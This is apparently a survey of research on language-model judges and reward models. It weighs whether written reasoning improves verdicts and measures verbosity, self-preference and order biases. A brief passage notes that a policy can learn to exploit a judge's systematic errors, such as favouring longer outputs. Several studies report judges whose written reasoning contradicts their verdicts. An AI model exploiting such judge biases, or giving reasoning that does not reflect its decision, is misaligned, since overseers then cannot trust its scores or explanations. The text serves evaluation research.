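Reasoning judges often beat direct ones, but the two usually differ in more than the reasoning. For example, the thinking models that did best in *CodeJudgeBench* were mostly newer and stronger in other ways. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers need to compare two judges with the same base model, training labels and evidence, where only one writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

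If a reward model that writes a critique before scoring matches human preferences better than one that scores directly, the critique may be helping at scoring time. Or it may help only during training, by teaching the model what to look for, in which case the trained model could score just as well without writing one. If the two models do equally well, the earlier gains came from the base model or the preference data.

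The simplest way to test whether reasoning helps is to switch it off in a trained judge and see whether accuracy falls. But a judge trained to reason before its verdict may do badly without reasoning just because it wasn't trained to work that way, so a fair test also includes a judge trained to answer directly.

### Tasks with something to check

Qwen3 models suit this comparison because the same weights can answer with or without a long chain of thought. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models judge each RewardBench pair in both orders. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

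| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 | 51.9 / 62.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 | 67.6 / 77.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 | 79.1 / 89.7 |

Thinking adds about ten points on average at every model size, and the base model can't explain the gain, since the weights are the same with thinking on or off. The gain varies widely by category and is largest in Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code (the paper's text names Chat Hard instead, but its table doesn't support that). On safety, the two smaller models gain almost nothing. Thinking also can't make up for a lack of basic ability. Even with it on, the smallest model stays below 50% on Chat Hard and safety, which is no better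 than chance.

The team also gave the 4-billion-parameter model other kinds of help with its reasoning switched off. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to a plain direct verdict.

| Help given to the judge | Average accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three direct verdicts, combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| A rubric for each type of task | 84.0 | 1.3 |
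| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Taking three direct verdicts uses more computation than thinking but adds less than a point, so extra computation alone evidently doesn't explain the gain from thinking. A rubric brings nearly half the benefit of thinking, and on safety it does better, with 95.3% against thinking's 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments apply a policy, such as when to refuse a request, and a rubric can state that policy for a judge that couldn't work it out by thinking longer.

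The figure of 1.8 often understates how much reasoning slows the judge. It includes the operations for reading the prompt, which the judge has to do in either mode, whereas much of the delay comes from generating tokens one after another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted tokens when they ran Qwen3 models in both modes. In one of their comparisons, reasoning raised the accuracy of the model with 1.7 billion parameters from 70.0% to 78.4% and took about 19 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.5% for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the one with 8 billion, each with about 6 times as many tokens.

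Even in direct mode, the prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict. The comparison therefore measures what long reasoning adds to that explanation, and it could miss a benefit the explanation already provides.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also compared what the judges wrote on individual pairs. One mathematics problem required counting how often 7 appears as a factor in the numbers from 1 to 50. The right count is 8, since there are seven multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contains the factor twice. In direct mode, the judge chose the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had miscounted the 7s in 49. In reasoning mode, it did the calculation and chose the other answer. On a question about why Mars is red, the judge identified in both modes that one answer wrongly attributed the color to copper oxide, so reasoning used more tokens without improving the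 judgment.

In a third case, reasoning led to the wrong verdict on a question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The reasoning judge faulted the better answer partly for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is preferable to a 256 Hz one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations. But the excerpt shows that the judge also chose the wrong multiple-choice option, so missing medical knowledge may have contributed just as much.

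If reasoning helps on some pairs and hurts on others, a developer could use it selectively. The team trained a small network, called a router, to decide from the text of each pair whether to switch reasoning on, within a token budget. They tried it with two judges based on Llama 3.1, one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and one that judged directly. Always using the reasoning judge gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the cost of the direct judge. The router reached 80.4% at about 2.5 times the cost. It could beat the reasoning judge only because the direct judge got some pairs right that the reasoning judge got wrong.

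The Qwen3 judges couldn't identify which pairs required reasoning. When asked whether they needed to reason about a pair, they answered yes more than 99% of the time.

Most labels in these benchmarks record which answer is correct, or which one follows an instruction or a safety policy. The code pairs, for example, set a working program against a faulty one. Neither team compared results with reasoning on and off for developers' choices between two plausible edits, and all the judges in TRACE that generate text wrote an explanation before choosing. The gains on code therefore show that reasoning helps a judge find errors, but skill at finding errors was only weakly related to predicting what developers chose.

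### Consistency instead of agreement

The order-swap and ranking tests by Feng, Wang and colleagues, part of a framework called SAGE, measure a judge's consistency without human labels. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly, so a good result doesn't mean people would agree with the judge's verdicts.

The team ran gpt-oss-120b, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, at low, medium and high effort. More effort made the model's verdicts more consistent, but the team describes the improvement as minor. Reusing one rubric per question improved consistency more. The experiment doesn't show what happens without reasoning, because even low effort involves some.

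Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that consistency is nevertheless a useful proxy for accuracy. If a true ranking exists, verdicts that form a cycle can't all be right, so the number of contradictions sets a minimum for the number of errors. Across 13 judges, inconsistency also had a rank correlation of almost 0.9 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. But those judges ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and strong models tend to do better on both measures. So the correlation doesn't establish that making one judge more consistent, by having it reason longer, would bring its verdicts closer to human preferences.

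More text can also make verdicts less stable. In ChatEval, copies of one model take on roles such as critic and scientist and debate the two answers before judging them. With Qwen3-4B, switching from a single judge to this debate raised the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% when the answers differed widely in quality, and from 38.6% to 65.1% when they were similar. The share stayed above the single judge's level even with a one-round debate or different roles.

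The team also gave 50 questions to 20 graduate-level annotators. On similar answers, the human verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different annotators judged the two orders, so the human figure measures how often two people disagree, not how often one person contradicts themselves, as the model did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model is more consistent than a person.

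### Replacing the reasoning with a fixed sentence

In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained judge's verdict depends on its reasoning at all. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to write a chain of thought about two images and then pick the one people preferred. At test time they replaced the chain of thought with the sentence "I have finished thinking." and asked for the verdict, keeping everything else the same.

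The test pairs came from image generators such as DALL·E 3 and Flux, which are newer than those used for the training data. The team used the 5,139 pairs with the clearest majorities, each with at least 20 votes. The judge scored 72% with its own reasoning and 73% with the fixed sentence. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the reasoning made no measurable difference.

Another check hints at why. The team had a separate language model, Qwen2.5-14B, compare each chain of thought with its verdict, and in 10.1% of cases it found that the reasoning favored one image while the verdict favored the other. No one checked these findings by hand, so the true rate may be different. But if a judge can contradict its own reasoning and still match people as often as before, its verdict must come largely from something other than its reasoning, presumably from the images directly.

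Gambashidze and colleagues then changed the training so that the reasoning had to matter. A frozen copy of the original model, which they call the listener, receives the images, the prompt and the judge's reasoning, but not its verdict. The listener's probability for the image that people preferred, p, becomes part of the reward:

reward = format + 0.5 · accuracy + 0.5 · max(0, p − 0.5)

The required format earns 1, and a correct verdict earns 0.5. If the judge gets both and its reasoning leads the listener to give the right image a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the listener gives it 0.5 or less, the reward is 1.5. If the reasoning brings the listener to 0.9 but the judge picks the wrong image, the reward is 1.2. The verdict counts for more than persuading the listener, which can add at most 0.25.

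The table gives the results of both kinds of training, in percent.

| Training reward | With its own reasoning | With the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Format and verdict | 72 | 73 |
| Format, verdict and listener | 76 | 70 |

After listener training, removing the reasoning lowered the judge's score by six points, far more than the margin of error, so its verdicts had come to depend on the text. This is evidence that writing can help at scoring time, but the six points overstate how much. When giving verdicts without reasoning, this judge does worse than a second judge trained without the listener, which scored 73%. A developer who wanted direct verdicts would use the second judge, so the practical gain from writing is closer to three points.

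Some of that gain may come from a more fine-grained reward rather than from better arguments. The listener's probability varies even when every verdict in a group is right, so GRPO can learn from many more training pairs than with a reward for the verdict alone. Another fine-grained reward might also have helped.

Even with the listener, the reasoning was not fully reliable. It contradicted the verdict in 8.3% of cases, down from 10.1%. The listener also rewards any reasoning it finds convincing, and it probably shares many of the judge's blind spots because it is a copy of the model that the judge started from. If both miss a distorted hand, the listener will reward reasoning that ignores the hand.

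The result without the listener is consistent with that of UnifiedReward-Think, the image and video judge from the previous section. Its score dropped by only 0.6 or 0.7 points when it judged without reasoning first.

### Ratings of creativity and image quality

In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked vision-language models to rate the creativity of single images from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with people's. They used 992 images made with DALL·E 3, each rated by three people, and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches. Three of the models could run with reasoning on or off. The prompt was the same in both modes and asked only for a number, so with reasoning off the models gave a score without reasoning first.

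The table gives the correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Images | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | AI-generated | 0.636 | 0.648 | +0.012 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | AI-generated | 0.572 | 0.570 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | AI-generated | 0.637 | 0.562 | −0.075 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Sketches | 0.550 | 0.544 | −0.005 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | Sketches | 0.462 | 0.444 | −0.018 |
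| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Sketches | 0.535 | 0.470 | −0.065 |

Reasoning never brought a model's ratings noticeably closer to people's. The changes in agreement for Kimi and GLM are small enough to be chance, but Qwen's two drops probably aren't. Reasoning did affect the ratings, since the correlation between a model's ratings in the two modes was only 0.51 to 0.76.

Orwig and Beaty also asked whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its rating. They removed all digits from each chain of thought and had a text-only model, GPT-5.4 Nano, guess the rating without seeing the image. Its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the real ratings and matched them exactly 69.8% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the text isn't just an after-the-fact justification, but the test can't rule that out. The rating would be just as easy to guess if the model had settled on it first and then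 written reasons for it.

The written description may matter less to the rating than it seems to. The models correctly identified what a sketch showed in about 65% of cases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings when they identified the object correctly and 0.43 when they didn't. If the ratings depended mainly on the descriptions, misidentifying the object should have lowered the correlation more.

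Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, removed the image instead of the reasoning. A judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rates the technical quality of a picture, such as its sharpness, without an undamaged original for comparison. It first describes the image, then scores it either with the image still available or from the description alone. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings over six datasets.

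| Training | Image and description | Description alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final score only | 0.801 | 0.737 |
| Scoring from the description | 0.801 | 0.735 |
| Scoring both ways (self-consistency) | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Describing an image whose score is given | 0.804 | 0.742 |

The descriptions contain much, but not all, of the information needed for scoring. Training the judge to score from its description, which Li and Nishida call the chain-of-thought method, changed almost nothing. Self-consistency training made the descriptions much more informative. Removing words such as "good" and "poor" lowered the correlation only from 0.783 to 0.780, so the improvement didn't come from stating the verdict in the descriptions.

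Even so, these better descriptions hardly improved the scores when the judge also had the image. Li and Nishida examined the judge's attention, its internal weighting of inputs, and found that the image almost completely dominated the score. Attention is a rough guide to what determines an output, but the correlations support the same conclusion. A description of a blurry photo contains no information about the blur that the judge couldn't get from the photo. A written calculation differs because it adds intermediate results that weren't in the prompt.

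The listener experiment shows that training can both tie the verdict to the text and improve accuracy. Here the text became more useful, but the scores didn't. The difference might be because Gambashidze and colleagues tested on images from new generators, where a judge's first impression may be less dependable.

### Critiques as a training signal

A model could learn from critiques and then judge without writing any. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) built such a reward model for image editing. As in Critique-out-Loud, one network has a language layer and a reward head, but here the reward head never reads a critique. It computes the score from the instruction and the images, so the language layer is needed only in training.

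The training data consist of human preferences between edits, along with 200,000 critiques by GPT-5. The loss combines the two:

L = (1 − α) · L_ranking + α · L_critique

The ranking loss is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows for uncertain scores, and the critique loss trains the model to reproduce GPT-5's text. α is 0.7 in the main version. Both losses adjust the same network, so the reward head can also use what the model learns from writing critiques, such as how to describe a flawed shadow.

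Yang and colleagues trained several versions on the same images and preferences, varying only the text. None of these versions writes any text when it scores. The table gives their accuracy on two sets of human preferences between edits, the second from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | RewardBench 2, editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
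| Critiques attached to the wrong images | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without the human score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to fit the human score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Training with critiques raised accuracy by 5.9 and 4.1 points, even when the model wrote no text before scoring. Training with captions, which describe what changed in the image but not whether the edit is good, produced roughly half of that gain. Learning to describe the edit accurately is evidently a large part of learning to judge it. Critiques written without the human score worked nearly as well as the others, so their value doesn't depend on revealing that score.

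The gain could come from GPT-5's abilities, since the version trained without text had no access to them. When GPT-5 rated the edits itself, it scored 75.5% and 61.9%, below even the version trained without text. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply copied a better judge, although the test probably counts tied ratings as errors, which would understate GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 may still have passed on an ability to notice details. Ruling this out would require training the model on its own critiques.

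The paper reports no timings, but the model needs the same computation per score as an ordinary scalar reward model. Yang and colleagues also used its scores to train the image editor OmniGen2, whose score on the automatic benchmark GEdit-Bench rose by 1.00 from 6.42, compared with a rise of 0.82 when they used the version of the reward model trained without text. On a second benchmark, the gains were 0.50 and 0.23, respectively.

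Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, also leave out the writing when they score images, but their model learns from another judge's scores instead of its text. The teacher, with 27 billion parameters, reasons about a generated image and then assigns a probability to each score on a five-level scale. The student has 9 billion parameters and learns to give the same probabilities at once:

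L = KL(teacher's scores after reasoning ‖ student's scores without reasoning)

KL measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The student isn't trained to imitate the reasoning. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to write either of two critiques of an image. If the critique omits a deformed hand, the teacher gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.8, and if it mentions the hand, the probability is 0.2. The student's output can't depend on which critique the teacher writes, so its average loss is lowest when it gives 4 a probability of 0.5. In principle, the student can therefore use a single token to approximate the result of sampling many critiques from the teacher and averaging their scores.

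Jin and colleagues tested their models on images that their own annotators had scored with a detailed rubric. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the annotators did.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens written per score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 27 billion | A chain of thought | 89.6 |
| Student | 9 billion | 1 | 88.6 |
| Trained like the teacher | 9 billion | About 750 | 84.0 |
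| Trained to reason as the teacher does | 9 billion | About 750 | 83.1 |
| Trained on human scores only | 9 billion | 1 | 74.6 |

The student scores within a point of its teacher and beats both models of its size that write out their reasoning. To score a group of eight images on one criterion, it writes 8 tokens, while the others write about 6,000. It still has to process every image, so the proportional saving in time is smaller than the saving in tokens. Jin and colleagues don't report the time saved.

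The student's 14-point lead over the model trained on human scores may be weaker evidence for reasoning as a training signal than it first appears. The student learns from a probability for every score, while that model learns from a single number per image, and this difference could explain the lead. A 27-billion-parameter teacher that didn't reason would also supply probabilities, but Jin and colleagues didn't train a student on those. They also mention that the teacher's score sometimes depends only weakly on its reasoning, because part of its training adjusts the scores directly.

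Another, more informative baseline of theirs follows a method called RewardDance. It learns from explanations placed after the score, so the explanation can't affect the score when the model is in use. It reached 78.2% with 9 billion parameters and 84.3% with 27 billion, compared with 74.6% and 81.4% for models trained on the scores alone. The methods differ in other ways too, but a gain of about three points is in line with what Yang and colleagues found.

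### The base model and the preference data

On images, the choice of base model often affects accuracy more than whether the model reasons. When Jin and colleagues trained models on human scores without reasoning, the larger one was 6.8 points more accurate than the smaller. Teaching the smaller model to reason with GRPO raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 77.0%. The same change added 4.7 points to the larger model, so a stronger base model may also gain more from reasoning.

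Orwig and Beaty's results vary even more between models. With reasoning off, the correlation with human ratings of sketches ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Switching reasoning on never changed a model's correlation by more than 0.075.

On EditReward-Bench, however, the critiques used in training made a larger difference than the base model. Yang and colleagues' version without critiques started from Qwen3-VL-8B and scored 79.2%, the same as the scalar model EditReward, which used the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Yang and colleagues applied their joint training to the older model, it reached 83.7%, only 1.4 points less than the newer model with the same training.

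Training on preference data can matter more than whether a judge reasons. Gambashidze and colleagues also tested their judges on ImageReward, an older set of human choices between images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.4% when it reasoned without preference training, and 66.9% after training on human choices with no reasoning. Training it to reason with GRPO gave 67.2%, and adding the listener raised that to 67.4%. The last two figures might have been higher with more data, since the team had the resources to train the reasoning judges on only 16% of the available pairs.

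## Verbosity, self-preference and order effects

Two judges can each agree with people on 70% of pairs but make very different mistakes. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that mostly favour longer outputs add up, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy against human votes can hide such differences. Of the four judge models it compared by regression, all but Skywork preferred longer answers.

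Judges have many biases, including the preference for answers with images that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 showed on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The best known are preferences for longer outputs, the judge's own outputs, and outputs in a particular position. These preferences count as bias only to the extent that people don't share them.

### Longer outputs

A judge has verbosity bias if it prefers longer outputs more strongly than people do. People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes because it is more complete. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time doesn't have this bias if people pick it equally often on the same pairs. The length of the judge's own critique is a separate matter, since a judge can write a thousand tokens and still choose the shorter program.

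Looking only at pairs that people rated as ties can separate a judge's preference from people's. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken chatbot answers and found that every judge significantly favoured the longer answer. This bias hardly changed the judges' ranking of the chatbots, because tied pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular chatbot benefited.

Regression makes use of all the pairs. In a simplified form, the model is

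P(A preferred) = σ(a + β · d)

Here d is how much longer output A is than output B, a is A's advantage at equal length, and β is the weight of length. If a is 0.2, β is 0.6 and d is 1, the predicted win rate is σ(a + βd) = σ(0.8), or 69%. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, σ(0.2), or 55%. Dubois and colleagues introduced this correction in 2024, and according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) it brought automatic rankings closer to those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. A later method compares each output with a reference answer of similar length.

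The correction can go too far, since it also removes any value people place on length. A researcher can measure the bias by fitting the same regression to the human votes and to the judge's verdicts. If β is 0.4 for people and 0.6 for the judge, only the difference of 0.2 is bias.

A controlled test changes only the length. Jayarao and colleagues had a language model pad answers with relevant but redundant sentences. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other, about 2.8 times its length. Other pairs had the same content with and without markdown, the formatting that produces headings and bullet points. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

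| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favour longer answers. One of the paper's summary claims is that all five judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts these figures. All the judges respond to content, since they chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time when Soumik cut an answer short.

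The length test assumes people would call each pair a tie, but Soumik checked a similar assumption only for formatting. Two annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for a formatting bias than for a length bias. The two are easy to confuse because chat answers with headings and lists are often longer.

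On ordinary pairs of answers, the length effect nearly disappears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released in spring 2026, on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0025. The longer answer in an ordinary pair also differs in content, which can push the verdict either way. The correlation also doesn't account for people's own preference for length, so a value near zero could mean that a judge values length less than people do.

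For code, Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt that presented one candidate program as more thorough, but left both programs unchanged. Such notes moved the judges' verdicts towards the favoured program, which raised accuracy when that program was correct and lowered it sharply when it wasn't. The judges evidently respond to text about a program, but the experiment doesn't show how they treat a program that is longer.

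Written reasoning can counter verbosity bias when the longer output contains an error, as in the problem about counting 7s. But four of TRACE's judges overweighted detailed explanations of code even though they wrote a short explanation before every verdict. Withholding whatever the policy could pad is more reliable. Chi and colleagues did this by giving their reward model interaction traces but not the code.

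### A judge's own outputs

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. A strong model may often choose its own output because that output is better, so how often it does so is weak evidence of self-preference without human votes for comparison.

Suppose a judge compares its own output with another model's on 100 pairs, and people favour the judge's output in 50 of them.

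| | People favour the judge's output | People favour the other output | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Judge picks its own output | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Judge picks the other output | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 60% | 72% |

The judge picks its own output 62 times, while people pick it 50 times. A judge with the same overall accuracy but no self-preference would agree with people on 36 pairs in each group and pick its own output 50 times.

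The count of 62 shows the judge's bias only because people split evenly. If people had favoured the judge's output in 70 pairs, and its agreement rates had stayed at 84% and 60%, the judge would have picked its own output about 71 times, nearly matching people's total despite being just as biased. The gap between the two agreement rates would still show the bias. But the gap can mislead if the judge's outputs tend to win by a lot and lose by a little, since clear wins are easier to recognise. Having an unrelated model judge the same pairs is a useful check.

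When code has tests, researchers can measure a judge's self-preference without human votes. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) from the judge's verdict on each program and averages the differences. If five of ten programs pass and the judge approves eight, the average is +0.3. A higher average for the judge's own programs than for other models' programs suggests self-preference.

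Two papers from 2024 proposed causes of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges prefer text to which they assign a high probability. This usually includes a judge's own outputs, because models tend to generate high-probability text, but it can also include another model's outputs.

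In GRPO training, a fixed bonus for the judge's own writing would cancel out, because all the outputs in a group come from the same policy. But a preference for familiar text would still affect training, because it would favour the most typical outputs in the group.

Later work gives some support to the familiarity account. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from other models. Changing the style of the answers, or the data used in the judge's later training, could reduce self-preference. This evidence is inconclusive because a judge may also recognise its own text by its style.

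#### Tests on code

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with right answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind. For code, each judge compared its own solutions to short Python problems with those of seven other models. In pairs where exactly one program was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own program, that choice was correct 85% of the time. But when its own program was the faulty one, the model still picked it 63% of the time.

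The next table shows how often five smaller or similar-sized judges picked their own faulty program over a correct one, in percent.

| Judge | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Related long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.6 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

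The same model weights produced the direct verdicts and the ones with short reasoning, so the reasoning probably caused the drop. The long-reasoning models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and apparently judged a different set of their own programs, which may partly explain their lower figures. The judges could also declare a tie, and the team counted conflicting verdicts from the two orders as ties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from verdicts that changed from the faulty program to a tie, rather than to the correct program.

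A judge may also accept its own faulty programs for reasons other than self-preference. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and would accept the same bug in another model's code. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the judge other models' programs with the same mistakes.

#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of unequal quality by using answers that were about equally good. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each model then judged such pairs in both orders. The measure is

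self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer both times − share where it picks a preselected answer by another model both times

The subtraction corrects for how often the judge firmly prefers one of any two equal answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the preselected answer in 43.4%, a difference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was −22.9 points, so it favoured other models' answers. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of other models. Two of those nine, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did no better than chance even when the answers differed widely in quality, so their results mean little.

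Scores from two models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini, determine which answers count as equal here, rather than human judgments. If both models overrate Claude's style, for instance, Claude's preference for other answers might be accurate. A check with three experts only partly supports the method. Their grouping of answers by quality matched the automatic grouping on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Only three of the 100 questions asked for code.

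Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and sometimes raised it slightly. Chen and colleagues' judges could use their reasoning to find a bug, but when two answers are equally good, there is nothing comparable to find. A better method was to have the judge choose between the answers on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and take the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the team computed the mean.

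Judges typically differ in how they rate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), some models rated their own answers as much as 38% lower than other judges did, and others up to 90% higher. Subtracting the same amount from every judge's self-ratings would increase the bias of those that already rate themselves too low.

#### Images and illustrated pages

The evidence for visual outputs is less direct. *EduIllustrate* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score their own and each other's illustrated teaching material. GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8%, 20.6 points more than Gemini gave it. Gemini gave its own work 88.8%, 9.2 points more than GPT-5 gave it. GPT-5 ranked itself first among the models, while Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. Without human votes, we can't tell whether GPT-5 scored its own work too high or Gemini scored it too low.

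*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies image captions and reports a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own captions higher than other judges did. The paper suggests that judges favor familiar wording, meaning text to which they assign a high probability, but this may not apply when they score pictures instead of text. Self-preference in the strict sense, where a judge favors its own outputs, is also less likely for images because many image generators are separate models from the judge.

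The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer, which costs nothing extra if a suitable one exists. But that judge can still have a bias that many other judges share.

### A preference shared by five judges

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found such a shared bias in judgments of fiction. Seven student readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from a shared premise. One story came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a non-reasoning counterpart (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The readers chose between the stories on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and gave an overall preference.

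Five judge configurations, built from Llama and Qwen models, scored each story separately on the same five qualities. Averaged over those qualities, the reasoning model's story scored higher in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons where the two scores differed, depending on the configuration. The readers chose it in 58.0% of their votes.

A gap like this does not prove bias by itself, because if 58% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always chose the majority's favorite would have picked it 100% of the time. But the majority's preference varied from pair to pair. For DeepSeek, the combined judge picked R1's story in 19 of 20 pairs, while R1 won 42.9% of the readers' overall votes. On those pairs, the judge matched the majority's overall preference 30% of the time.

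The readers also agreed with one another on the overall choice only 51.9% of the time, so no judge could have predicted individual votes well. The judges were therefore wrong to be nearly unanimous, even where the direction of their preference was right. The judges' scores had correlated at 0.644 with human ratings of an older set of stories, in which quality varied more, so a judge that passes validation on easy comparisons can still fail on close ones.

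Self-preference can't explain the result, because none of the judges wrote the stories. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, since the reasoning models' stories were less predictable than the others to Llama 3.1 70B, which three of the configurations used. Shorter sentences went with higher scores, and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o. But R1 and V3 write sentences of similar length, so sentence length can explain only part of the pattern.

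Reasoning before scoring reduced the skew but did not remove it. With ten example ratings in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the reasoning model in 98.8% of decisive comparisons when it scored directly and 87.4% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also raised the number of ties from 53 to 76 out of 300 comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, the figures are 90.2% and 77.7%, still far above the readers' 58.0%.

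This result on fiction is only indirect evidence for code and images, where a judge can check whether a program works or a picture contains what the prompt asked for. It is most relevant to choices that depend on taste, such as those between two working programs or two equally faithful images.

### Order effects

An order effect is a change in a pairwise verdict when only the order of the outputs changes. Researchers can measure it against human votes by comparing the judge's accuracy when people's choice comes first with its accuracy when that choice comes second. If the figures are 80% and 60%, the judge is right 70% of the time overall and picks the first output 60% of the time. People can have order effects too. For example, a developer might accept the first code suggestion without reading the second, so the pairs people vote on should also be randomly ordered.

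*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences on a verdict. The judge answers on a scale from +2 (the first output is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is its real preference for output A and b is its preference for the first position, the verdicts are

A first: v_1 = q + b

A second: v_2 = −q + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

q = (v_1 − v_2) / 2 and b = (v_1 + v_2) / 2

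Suppose the judge answers +2 when A comes first and +1 when A comes second. Then its preference for A (q) is 0.5, and its bias toward whichever response it reads first (b) is 1.5. The method is less accurate near the ends of the scale, because a judge can't answer +3 when a strong preference and a strong position bias favor the same response.

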